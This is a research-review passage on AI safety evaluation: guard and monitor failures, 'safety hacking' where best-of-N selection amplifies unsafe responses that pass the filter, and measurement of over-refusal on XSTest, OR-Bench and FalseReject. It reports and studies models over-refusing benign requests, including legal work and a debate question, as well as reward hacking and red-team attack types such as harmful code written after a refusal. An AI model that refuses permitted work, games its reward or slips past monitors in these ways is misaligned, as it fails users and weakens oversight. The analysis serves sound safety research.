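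Some tasks are harmful only as a whole. *AgentHazard* (2026) splits harmful computer tasks into steps that each look harmless. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of the tasks from the first step alone and 27% when it read every step, and that 27% was the best result of any guard tested. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, flagged between 15% and 17% of the full tasks, so a larger model did not help. Safe RLHF's cost model scores one question and one answer at a time, so it could miss a harm that comes from combining several replies, even if it scored each one correctly.

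In other cases, the danger comes after the user follows the advice. For *OOD-MMSafe*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 455 pairs, each with an image and an innocent-sounding question. A pair might show a charcoal grill inside a closed tent and ask how to keep it burning overnight. Two language models scored whether each tested model noticed the hazard. Wen and colleagues then rewrote the questions to state a malicious purpose and ran the test again.

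| Failed to identify the hazard, % | Innocent wording | Malicious wording | Innocent wording with a written safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.5 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.7 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.5 | 8.1 | 16.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92.3 | 54.5 | 60.9 |

The failure rates in the first column are higher than they would be on a random sample, because the researchers kept items that frontier models had failed on. The difference between the columns is more informative, because it shows that most of these models could recognise the danger when the wording pointed to it. A safety policy for the relevant category also helped a lot, although it told the model what type of danger to look for.

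Wen and colleagues then tried ordinary safety training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO cut failures by 38.9 percentage points on malicious wording but only 14.1 on innocent wording. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it raised failures on innocent wording from 67.5% to 69.0% with one dataset and to 78.7% with another, BeaverTails-V. The paper's text reports the 1.5-point increase as the BeaverTails-V result, but in the results table it belongs to the other dataset.

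Punctuation made up 56.1% of the tokens whose probabilities DPO changed most in Qwen3-VL-4B. When the researchers gave the model a written safety policy instead, the largest changes fell more on words that carry meaning. They conclude that DPO taught this model the format of a safe reply more than foresight. The token counts fit that explanation but do not prove it, since any change of layout also shifts punctuation. The training did not harm every model, since the BeaverTails-V data reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failure rate from 82.6% to 70.5%.

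The researchers' own training method, which rewards text that becomes more likely when the model is given the safety policy, cut Qwen3-VL-4B's failure rate to 5.7%. The training data included 1,583 examples the researchers had collected themselves, so these hazards were no longer new to the model. None of these runs used a cost constraint, but a cost model trained on labels based on whether a reply looks safe would have the same weakness.

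### Three rounds of labels and attacks

Labels also go out of date as training changes the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that standard reward model training gives a consistent estimate only for the first policy update. More data from the starting policy would not solve the problem. The paper gives extra weight to the old examples that the new policy is most likely to write, but reweighting cannot add kinds of response that the old data lack.

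Dai and colleagues collected new data instead. Each of their three rounds followed the same procedure:

1. The researchers chose a mix of prompts, including ordinary requests, safety-related prompts that the current policy already handled well, and ones that it did not. From the second round, they added prompts from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful responses.
2. The current policy wrote new responses, which annotators labelled and ranked.
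3. The team trained a new reward model and a new cost model.
4. The team trained the policy against both scorers. The result became the starting policy for the next round, and the KL penalty then measured distance from this new starting point.

The successful attacks fell into four types. Some led the policy to refuse but still supply harmful content. Others asked it to play a role, to explain the advantages of something harmful, or to follow a harmful instruction embedded in a particular format. In one attack, the policy declined to judge officials by race when asked directly but wrote a Python program that did so.

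Each round starts with a cost model trained on the current policy's own responses, which removes most of the accumulated drift. The policy then drifts again until the next round, and no new cost model corrects the drift from the third and final round. Red-teaming finds only the attacks that the researchers think of, and annotators label a new kind of harm only if they recognise it under one of the 14 categories. The procedure also covers only single exchanges. A tenth of each round's red-team prompts went into the evaluation set, so Safe RLHF's low final harm rate partly reflects harms that the team had already found.

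Rare harms are also difficult to find by sampling. If one response in 1,000 contains a certain harm, 300 random responses have only a 26% chance of including it:

$$1-(1-0.001)^{300}\approx0.26$$

If a harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 responses, it takes a random sample of about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Red-teaming improves these odds by concentrating on likely weak points, but finding no harms there is weak evidence about untested areas.

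### How selection favors missed harms

Choosing the response with the highest reward can also find rare harms, but the user sees them instead of an annotator. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a common method in which a language model writes $N$ responses, a safety filter discards those with a safety score below a cut-off $b$, and the system returns the remaining response with the highest learned reward.

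Safety hacking occurs when the system returns an unsafe response that passed the filter. It happens in two stages. The first is contamination, in which the filter admits some unsafe responses. The second is amplification, in which the system returns those responses more often than their share of the admitted responses would suggest, because they have high rewards.

Take any reward level $t$. Let $\Psi_A$ be the probability that a single sampled response is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above $t$, and let $\Psi_B$ be the same probability for an unsafe response. Then

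$$\Pr[\text{unsafe response returned}]\;\ge\;(1-\Psi_A)^N-(1-\Psi_A-\Psi_B)^N$$

The first term on the right is the probability that no admitted safe response scores above $t$. The second is the probability that no admitted response, safe or unsafe, scores above $t$. Their difference is the probability that at least one admitted unsafe response scores above $t$ and no admitted safe one does, in which case the highest-scoring admitted response is unsafe.

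Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score above every safe response. Setting $t$ at the highest safe reward gives $\Psi_A = 0$ and $\Psi_B = 0.01$, so the bound is $1-0.99^N$. The chance of returning an unsafe response is then at least 63% with 100 samples and at least 99% with 500. If the filter admitted nearly everything, a system that picked an admitted response at random would return one of these unsafe responses about 1% of the time.

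Safe responses that also score above $t$ lower the bound. If they make up one sample in 1,000, it falls to 57% with 100 samples and 60% with 500. As $N$ grows, the outcome depends on which kind of response is more common at the highest rewards. Wachi and colleagues show this in a simulation where 39% of samples are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass it, and the filter rejects the rest. The unsafe responses have lower true rewards, but the reward model's errors on them are five times as large. The rate of safety hacking rises from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. When the errors are equally large for both kinds, the rate falls to zero by 32 samples.

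### Average error and distance from the original model

A filter and a reward model can both have small average errors and still let an unsafe response be selected, because average error mostly reflects typical responses and selection depends on the top of the ranking. In a simplified case, there are only two possible responses. The safe one has a probability of 0.999, and both models score it without error. The unsafe one has a probability of 0.001, and the filter gives it a safety score of 0.95 when the correct score is 0. The filter's root-mean-square error over random samples is only 0.03. If the reward model overrates the unsafe response by 0.1, its root-mean-square error is about 0.003. The unsafe response is still selected every time it appears, and with 3,000 samples it appears 95% of the time. Reducing the reward error further would not help as long as the unsafe response ranks first.

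Limiting how far the final choice can move from the original distribution reduces amplification. Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of admitted responses before any selection by reward. Let $C$ be the average factor by which the final policy raises the probability of the responses it returns, compared with choosing at random from those admitted. Wachi and colleagues prove that

$$\big|\Pr[\text{unsafe response returned}]-\kappa\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

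If $\kappa$ is 1% and $C$ is 2, the system returns an unsafe response at most about 11% of the time, however many samples it draws. With no selection by reward, $C$ is 1 and the system still returns unsafe responses at the rate $\kappa$, because staying close to the original distribution cannot identify the responses that the filter wrongly admitted.

### A test with Safe RLHF's reward model

Wachi and colleagues tested this on 714 harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 responses to each, Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and Safe RLHF's own reward model ranked those that passed. A separate classifier from HarmBench was used to identify the truly unsafe responses. The rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% with one response per prompt to 13.4% with 256.

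With 256 samples, only 1.6 percentage points of that rate came from cases where no safe response had passed the filter. The other 11.7 came from cases where an unsafe response outscored every safe one. Replacing Safe RLHF's reward model with Skywork, a newer one, lowered the rate to 6.8% at the same sample count. The candidates, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were the same in both tests, so the difference came from how the two models ranked the responses.

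This result is unsurprising, because Safe RLHF's annotators ranked answers for helpfulness without considering law or morality. Its reward model was bound to favor some harmful answers, and when the cost model misses one, no harm penalty offsets its reward.

A different filter, ShieldGemma, produced a smaller rise, from 12.1% to 14.8%. With Safe RLHF's reward model, the method that limits distance kept the rate closer to that of random selection, but with Skywork it did worse than taking the highest reward, at 8.7% against 6.8%. Skywork's highest-scoring responses were more often safe, so limiting the selection lost some of that benefit.

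The absolute rates are uncertain because the HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, its F1 was 84.3% on HarmBench's responses but 45.7% on WildGuardTest. Wachi and colleagues drew their prompts from HarmBench and two similar collections, where the classifier is probably more accurate than on WildGuardTest.

### From selection to training

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking under strong optimisation in reinforcement learning, DPO and response selection. The mechanism should therefore also apply to training, but the percentages may not.

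Safe RLHF has no hard filter, which in one respect makes a missed harm worse. Suppose a safe answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −2, and a harmful answer that the cost model misses has a reward of 3 and a cost of −3. The harmful answer has the higher combined score at every multiplier, and raising the multiplier widens its lead. The harmful answer also lowers the average cost, which lowers the shared multiplier.

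The KL penalty limits how far training can move the policy, but it may still allow a policy that produces only missed harms. If missed harms made up 1% of the original policy's output, a policy that produced nothing else could, in principle, have a KL divergence from the original of only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. This is close to the divergence from selecting the best of $N = 256$ samples, which is about $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, or 4.5.

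Training also searches differently from selection, which can return only what an unchanged model happens to write. The proofs assume independent samples, but during training each batch comes from a policy shaped by earlier scores. Wachi and colleagues suggest that this feedback could amplify errors more strongly, though they did not test it. A trained policy could also apply a harmful pattern to other prompts. However, it must answer every prompt with one set of weights, and it may never find the highest-scoring response to any of them. In Lee and colleagues' training runs, the amount of harm that the judge passed fell under some rewards and rose under others.

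Developers can still get an early warning before training by using their own reward and cost models to pick the best of 1, 16 and 256 responses to the same prompts, and having people read the selected responses. If these become more harmful as the number of samples grows, both models are missing the same harms, which training may reinforce.

### What a stricter filter costs

Raising the cut-off $b$ removes responses, so the filter can only admit fewer unsafe responses and reject more safe ones. The proofs of Wachi and colleagues give a ceiling for each error. If $\varepsilon$ is the filter's root-mean-square error, then

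$$\Pr[\text{unsafe and admitted}]\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{b^2},\qquad \Pr[\text{safe and rejected}]\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{(1-b)^2}$$

Unsafe responses should score 0 and safe ones 1, so the score is off by at least $b$ when an unsafe response passes and by more than $1-b$ when a safe one fails. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 and a cut-off of 0.5, the ceiling on the rate of each mistake is 1%. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 lowers the ceiling for unsafe responses to 0.28%, but raises the one for safe responses to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Actual error rates may be far below these ceilings. A stricter filter can also increase the unsafe share of the responses that pass, if it removes a larger fraction of the safe responses than of the unsafe ones.

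The two versions of Aegis Guard show the trade-off. The stricter, defensive version scores 13 points higher than the permissive version on ExpGuardTest, where harm is easy to overlook. It scores 6.5 points lower on WildGuardTest, probably because its extra flags include many false alarms.

A lower tolerance for risk doesn't help much when the filter and the policy miss the same harms. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests, with each monitor set to flag 1% of ordinary benign prompts. Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that the language model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4 at one common setting. The monitors' misses were therefore mostly requests that the model answered, where the monitor was the only protection.

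Karne also examined 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another. The best monitor missed 153 of them. Letting it flag 1.8% of benign prompts instead of 1% reduced the misses to 116. The text-based guards missed more than a third of the requests even when they flagged 10% of benign prompts. Combining monitors helped little, because most pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict.

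Retraining worked better than moving the cut-off. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on several wordings of each harmful request. Among the harmful requests that the model answers, the share Qwen3Guard caught rose from 24% to 98%, but it also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests in matching wordings reduced those false alarms, and the share caught fell to 89%.

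## Measuring refusals of benign requests

Users notice a cost model's false alarms mainly as refusals. Developers can count those refusals in the finished model without examining the cost model at all:

1. Collect benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, because ordinary prompts draw too few refusals to measure.
2. Add harmful prompts, ideally the same sentences with one small change, such as "kill a person" in place of "kill a Python process".
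3. Generate a response to each prompt with the same settings and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that users will get.
4. Classify each response as an answer, a full refusal or a partial refusal, which both refuses and answers.
5. Report two error rates together: the share of benign prompts refused and the share of harmful prompts answered.

Three invented models show why both rates are needed.

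| Invented model | Harmful prompts refused, of 200 | Benign prompts refused, of 250 | Correct, of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 10 | 430 (95.6%) |
| B | 190 | 75 | 365 (81.1%) |
| C | 120 | 5 | 365 (81.1%) |

A and B have the same results on harmful prompts, but B refuses 30% of benign prompts and A refuses 4%. The combined score in the last column differs between A and B, but it is the same for B and C, even though C answers 80 harmful prompts.

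The combined score also depends on the mix of prompts. Harmful requests make up 44% of this test but probably far less of real use. If 10,000 requests with alarming wording included 100 harmful ones, B would refuse 95 of the harmful requests and 2,970 of the benign ones, while C would refuse 60 harmful and 198 benign ones. B would therefore stop 35 more harmful requests than C but refuse 2,772 more benign ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 35 requests could lead to, which the score doesn't measure.

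### XSTest

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the *XSTest* prompts by hand, using dictionaries and GPT-4 to help find suitable words. The 250 benign prompts cover ten types, with 25 of each. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense, as in "killing time", or for a harmless act, as in "killing weeds". Others ask about violence in video games, historical events, definitions of crimes, or the private details of fictional characters. The team then changed as few words as possible to produce 200 harmful counterparts.

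The researchers decided which prompts were benign and aimed for cases that any reader would find clear, but a few are still arguable. Röttger and colleagues accept that a developer might want a model to refuse violent requests set in fiction, because users often disguise real requests as fiction.

Three of the researchers classified the responses, with two people labelling each one. The two labels matched for 94% to 98% of responses, depending on the model. Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the benign prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without its original system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partially refused 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters' private details. Röttger and colleagues think the models had learned to react to single words, since Llama 2 often correctly identified a question as being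 about a video game and still refused it.

XSTest is now easy, and by 2024 Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of its benign prompts. The prompts have been public since 2023, so a newer model's low refusal rate could reflect familiarity with the test, which it may have seen in training. Every prompt is a single English sentence with no surrounding conversation. Röttger and colleagues say that XSTest can reveal specific weaknesses, but that a good result does not establish general strength.

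### OR-Bench

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write and check its prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, produced 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts meant to sound dangerous but be harmless. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro decided by majority vote whether each prompt was benign. Mistral-7B answered the prompts that failed the vote, and if the voting models judged an answer safe, its prompt was also counted as benign. The final set has 80,000 benign prompts, and a separate set has about 600 harmful ones.

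The second chance is a weak point, since a small model may give a harmless answer only because it doesn't know the harmful one. Some of the prompts are also ambiguous. One asks for legitimate ways to protect assets from being discovered, which could come from someone worried about burglars or someone hiding money from a court.

Cui and colleagues checked the three-model panel's votes on 100 prompts. They took the correct label to be the majority of five votes, with three from hired workers, one from a member of the team, and one from the panel itself, so the panel was partly compared with its own vote. It agreed with the majority on 93 prompts, but it passed 16% of the harmful ones as benign. The published percentages fit 4 errors on 25 harmful prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%.

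If a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, Cui and colleagues calculate that 1.8% would be harmful afterwards. That is about 1,440 of the 80,000, too few to change a model's overall refusal rate much. Harmful prompts could make up a much larger share of the hard subset, OR-Bench-Hard. It contains 1,319 prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and choosing prompts this way also selects those that models were right to refuse. The real share is unknown, but it would be 11% if a tenth of the 1,440 entered the subset and 55% if half did.

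The selection also makes some models appear to refuse more often than they do in ordinary use. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset, and Cui and colleagues say the full set is the better guide for the Claude models. Llama-3.1-70B, a newer model, refused only 3.0% of the hard subset. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88.0% of it, although it was one of the three voting models. Either the other two often outvoted it, or it refused prompts it had classified as harmless.

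The choice of voters also affects the labels. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a voter and rejected it as too conservative. It refused 91.0% of the hard subset, and those refusals count as errors by the standards of the models used as voters, which came from three other companies.

### FalseReject

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, used several language models in a loop to write benign prompts that models refuse. One model extracts people, places, objects and ideas from existing harmful prompts. A second uses these to write a benign prompt that seems harmful, and a third judges whether the prompt is actually unsafe. A pool of other models then tries to answer it. The loop keeps the prompt only if at least one of them refuses and a final check finds the prompt benign. Otherwise, the second model revises it using the feedback.

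The loop produced about 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. The researchers set aside 15,000 for training models to refuse less. Human annotators chose the 1,100 test prompts, looking for ones that seemed sensitive but that a model could answer safely given enough context. This standard is looser than XSTest's because the prompt itself may not supply that context, so a model that asks what the user has in mind, or answers only the harmless reading, may be behaving sensibly.

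Zhang and colleagues allow for this with three classes of response: direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. Their "useful safety rate" always counts partial compliance as correct, along with full compliance on benign prompts and refusal on harmful ones. A model that gave only cautious partial answers would therefore score 100% on both kinds of prompt. Training that produces the evasive answers described earlier could improve this measure even if the model never gave a complete answer.

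Reporting full compliance separately shows how many responses were only partial. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 87.5% of the benign test prompts and had a useful safety rate of 99.7%, so about 12% of its responses were partial. For Microsoft's Phi-4 models, the gap between the two rates was 30 to 40 percentage points. Llama-3.1-405B fully complied with 56.3% of the prompts, compared with 78.4% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, so size did not predict full compliance.

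Zhang and colleagues also ran one fixed group of models on several test sets. On average, the models refused 6.2% of OR-Bench, 12.1% of XSTest and 40.5% of FalseReject. The FalseReject figure is high largely because the test set's filter removed every prompt that no model refused. None of these averages estimates how often models refuse ordinary requests from users.

### Recognising a refusal

The measured rate also depends on how researchers recognise a refusal. The method that takes the least computation searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Another asks a language model to classify the response. Röttger and colleagues compared both methods with their own labels. In cells with two figures, the first is for full refusals and the second for partial ones.

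| Benign XSTest prompts refused, % (Röttger and colleagues) | People | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with system prompt | 38.0 + 21.6 | 48.4 | 30.4 + 5.6 |
| Llama 2 without system prompt | 14.0 + 15.6 | 26.8 | 12.4 + 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 + 2.0 | 13.2 | 6.4 + 0.0 |

On benign prompts, phrase matching counted too few refusals by Llama 2 and too many by GPT-4. It counted one helpful reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began by saying sorry for the loss. The errors were larger on harmful prompts. Human annotators found that Mistral-7B fully or partially refused 36% of them, while phrase matching found 7.5%. When GPT-4 was used to classify the replies, its counts of full refusals on benign prompts were close to the human counts, except for Llama 2 with its system prompt. However, it missed most of the partial refusals.

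Cui and colleagues used phrase matching for the full OR-Bench set and GPT-4 for the smaller sets. On samples of responses, the two methods differed by only 2.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2% for Llama-3-70B. But their list of phrases includes "I understand" and "It's important to note", which can also open a good answer. Phrase matching would also miss a vague reply that used none of the listed phrases.

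Human labels can miss such replies too. Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, even if it was wrong or irrelevant.

A guard classifier is unsuitable for measuring false refusals because it classifies responses by whether they contain harm. A refusal to help someone buy a can of Coke contains none, so the classifier correctly labels it safe. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by testing versions of Gemma-2-9B on XSTest. For one fine-tuned version, phrase matching gave an over-refusal rate of 36.0% and Llama Guard 3 gave 0.0%. For another, the rates were 31.6% and 0.8%. Phrase matching makes errors, but they could hardly explain gaps this large.

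The same objection applies to a cost model used for evaluation, since refusals can lower the average cost.

### An audit of 21 models

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured false refusals and unsafe compliance in 21 open-weight models, using XSTest, OR-Bench and two collections of text about demographic groups. Two judge models, instructed to count evasion as refusal, classified each response as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but the judges agreed much less about harm.

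The table gives results from the main judge for six of the models. The third column of figures is a recalculation of the published XSTest rates, which appear to have the wrong denominator. A share of the 250 benign prompts must be a multiple of 0.4%. Llama-3-8B's published rate of 4.22% is not, but it matches 19 refusals out of all 450 prompts. Out of the 250 benign prompts, 19 refusals would be 7.6%.

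| %, Al Hasan and Biswas | Benign OR-Bench prompts refused | Benign XSTest prompts refused, as published | The same, out of 250 | Unsafe answers to harmful OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4 | 9.8 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5 | 8.9 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.7 |
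| Airavata-7B | 40.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 11.7 |

Al Hasan and Biswas write that several models refuse substantially more on XSTest than on OR-Bench. Few of their published rates fit that description, but the correction also resolves this discrepancy. Among 19 of the models, six have a higher rate on XSTest as published, and 11 do after the correction.

Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the differences to how the tests are designed. XSTest prompts combine alarming words with an obvious harmless meaning, so they mainly detect models that react to vocabulary. Many OR-Bench prompts concern subjects that are sensitive even when a model understands every word. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to help create a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. Airavata, a model built for Hindi, refused two fifths of OR-Bench prompts and almost no XSTest prompts.

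A result on one of these tests can therefore reverse on the other. Llama-3-8B refused slightly more OR-Bench prompts than the older Llama-2-7B, but less than half as many XSTest prompts. Refusal rates also depend on the subset. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B refused 69.3% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, six times its rate on the full set in the audit. A developer who reports that training reduced over-refusal should name the test set, the subset and the method of detecting refusals, and show the reduction on at least two test sets built in different ways.

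An average refusal rate can also hide higher rates for prompts that mention particular groups. In one of the demographic collections, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of benign prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

### Does safety require over-refusal?

The two large comparisons seem to disagree about whether safer models refuse more benign prompts. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing the benign prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and unsafe answers, and concluded that the two errors are effectively independent.

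That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata, which has by far the highest over-refusal rate and also gives many unsafe answers. Without it, the correlation across 18 of the other models is about −0.41, so models that refused more benign prompts tended to give fewer unsafe answers. With so few models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. A rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, is about −0.33 with Airavata included. The audit is therefore compatible with a moderate trade-off, weaker than the one Cui and colleagues found on prompts selected for being refused.

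Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both over-refusal and unsafe answers, so a model can avoid much of the trade-off between them on these tests. Airavata's results show that frequent refusals do not guarantee safety. A low over-refusal rate is equally weak evidence that a model can tell harmful prompts from benign ones, since DeepSeek-R1-7B refused almost no benign prompts but gave unsafe answers to 30% of the harmful ones.

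None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a harm-cost constraint, because they cover released models, whose developers combined several kinds of training and often did not publish the data. Röttger and colleagues suspected that Llama 2's safety data used words such as "killing" mostly in violent contexts, but they could not check. Al Hasan and Biswas found similar refusal rates within model families and attribute the similarity to post-training, but they did not vary post-training, and the differences between families were not statistically significant.

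The Llama runs by Lee and colleagues are a better-controlled comparison, because the reward was known and the starting model was the same, but they also had no cost constraint. To measure the constraint's own effect, developers would need to test one starting model before training, after training on the reward alone, and after training under the constraint at several thresholds.

### Frontier models

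Leading developers report that their recent models seldom refuse benign requests. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's over-refusal rates as among the lowest of any recent model, and reports very low rates for Claude Fable 5 in its tests on usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots the safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in both respects, and is also less likely to add unnecessary or judgmental caveats. Measuring these caveats is useful because a refusal count would miss them.

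These statements can't be used to rank companies, because each developer uses its own prompts and graders. OpenAI built its benchmark of harmful requests from difficult cases, so error rates on it don't represent those in ordinary traffic.

Tests of the model alone can also miss refusals caused by separate classifiers, which developers often run to block a request or pass it to another model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its index of useful work were passed from Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these were science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

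Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They still block some benign uses and trigger more readily than Opus 5's. A security researcher can therefore face frequent refusals even if the model itself has a very low over-refusal rate. Developers should publish results for both the model alone and the complete product.

### Refusals in criminal law

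Criminal lawyers routinely work with descriptions of violence and sexual offences, and many cannot send confidential files to an outside company. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small models that a court could run on its own computers: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3 8B and Apertus 8B. They added different introductions to 1,000 benign OR-Bench prompts. In one, the user claimed to be a defence lawyer, and in another, legal counsel at a national supreme court.

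Both introductions that gave a legitimate reason for the request significantly increased refusals by Llama, Gemma and Apertus, although users might expect such a reason to make a model more willing to help. For Gemma and Apertus, these introductions caused more refusals than one that told the model to ignore its restrictions. Qwen refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without an introduction and did not refuse significantly more with one.

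The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments, in three languages.

| Paragraphs refused, % (Kucherenko and colleagues), without → with the supreme court introduction | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 → 69.0 | 12.5 → 23.4 | 25.6 → 28.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4 → 3.9 | 1.1 → 19.3 | 0.8 → 2.5 |
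| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.4 |

Gemma's refusals rose on the benchmark prompts but not on the judgments, so the benchmark did not predict its behaviour on this task. Llama's refusals rose sharply in English but only slightly in German. A court that tested Llama only in German, or without the introduction its staff would use, would badly underestimate how often it refuses.

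Kucherenko and colleagues do not know why the introductions have this effect. Other standing instructions can have a similar effect. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be both helpful and safe, its refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 points on benign ones. The legal study used only benign material, so it cannot show whether claiming to be a lawyer also makes these models refuse harmful requests more often.

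## Checking a claimed safety gain when the judge is a model

By human labels, three rounds of Safe RLHF cut the share of harmful responses from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% for the final one, Beaver-v3. Dai and colleagues also relied on GPT-4 and on scoring models they had trained themselves, and many later experiments use few human labels or none. A model judge can repeat the cost model's mistakes or add its own, and either can make a policy look safer than it is.

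### What each of Safe RLHF's measurements can show

Crowdworkers labelled responses safe or unsafe, which gave the two percentages. People and GPT-4 also compared different models' responses to the same prompt. The team converted their choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap $D$ between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. On the usual scale,

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

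| Beaver-v3 against Alpaca-7B | Helpfulness gain | Implied win rate | Harmlessness gain | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 364 | 89% | 238 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 245 | 80% | 268 | 82% |

GPT-4's harmlessness rating partly measures helpfulness. The rating instructions list the annotators' 14 categories, but they also call for higher scores when a response follows the user's instructions, and for safe responses to add helpful information. This discourages bare refusals. On politics, however, the criterion is whether the model "skillfully avoids or neutrally handles" controversy, so a model can earn credit by avoiding the question.

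For quick checks, the team scored responses with the unified reward and cost models. These were trained on the same three rounds of labels as the scorers used in training, so they probably share many of the same errors. For example, if 530 of 1,000 responses are harmful before training and the cost model used in training misses 53 of them, removing the 477 it detects leaves a true harm rate of 5.3%. A second scorer trained on the same labels might miss 80% of the remaining 53 and give a harm rate of about 1.1%. A judge with unrelated errors that misses 10% of harmful responses would give about 4.8%. A low score from the unified cost model therefore shows that training lowered the kind of score it targeted, but is weaker evidence that harm fell.

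Human labels don't have this problem, because a person can recognise a dangerous response that the cost model scored as safe. But people label the training data and the evaluation under the same guidelines. If the 14 categories leave out a harm, crowdworkers have little reason to mark it in either, and an empty reply counts as safe in both. The fall to 2.45% is good evidence that the harms in those categories became much rarer on the evaluation prompts.

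### Whether over-refusal could have shown

The category prompts and red-team prompts in the evaluation set were meant to test safety. Dai and colleagues don't itemise the prompts from open-source datasets, so these may include some benign questions. They don't report a refusal rate or a test on pseudo-harmful prompts in the main text or the appendices. XSTest appeared in the same year, so such tests were not yet routine.

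Over-refusal could have shown up only in the helpfulness comparisons, where it would have been easy to miss. Suppose a tenth of the prompts were benign, and Beaver-v3 would win 89% of all helpfulness comparisons if it didn't over-refuse. If it refused half of the benign prompts and lost all of those comparisons, its win rate would fall to about 85% and its Elo gain from 364 to about 295, so it would still appear much more helpful than the starting model.

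Some refusals may even have counted as improvements. One published red-team prompt asks for the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2, the second-round model, gives a fairly ordinary case for selective admissions. Beaver-v3 declines because the idea "goes against every principle of equitable and quality education". The researchers present the first reply as a successful attack and the second as the repair, but a student preparing for a debate would probably not consider the refusal an improvement.

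### Why judges agree about refusals more than about harm

In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, the rates from the two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, the two judges' rates were 8.61% and 8.71% for over-refusal, but 0.11% and 1.12% for harmful compliance, a tenfold difference.

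Judges can usually recognize a refusal from its wording, but to label a response harmful they must decide how much help is too much. The judges disagreed mostly about responses with partial disclaimers, indirect assistance or a safety warning before the answer. Training against a cost model can produce more of these mixed responses, as the runs with WildGuard suggested, so judges may become less reliable when developers need them to measure the effect of training.

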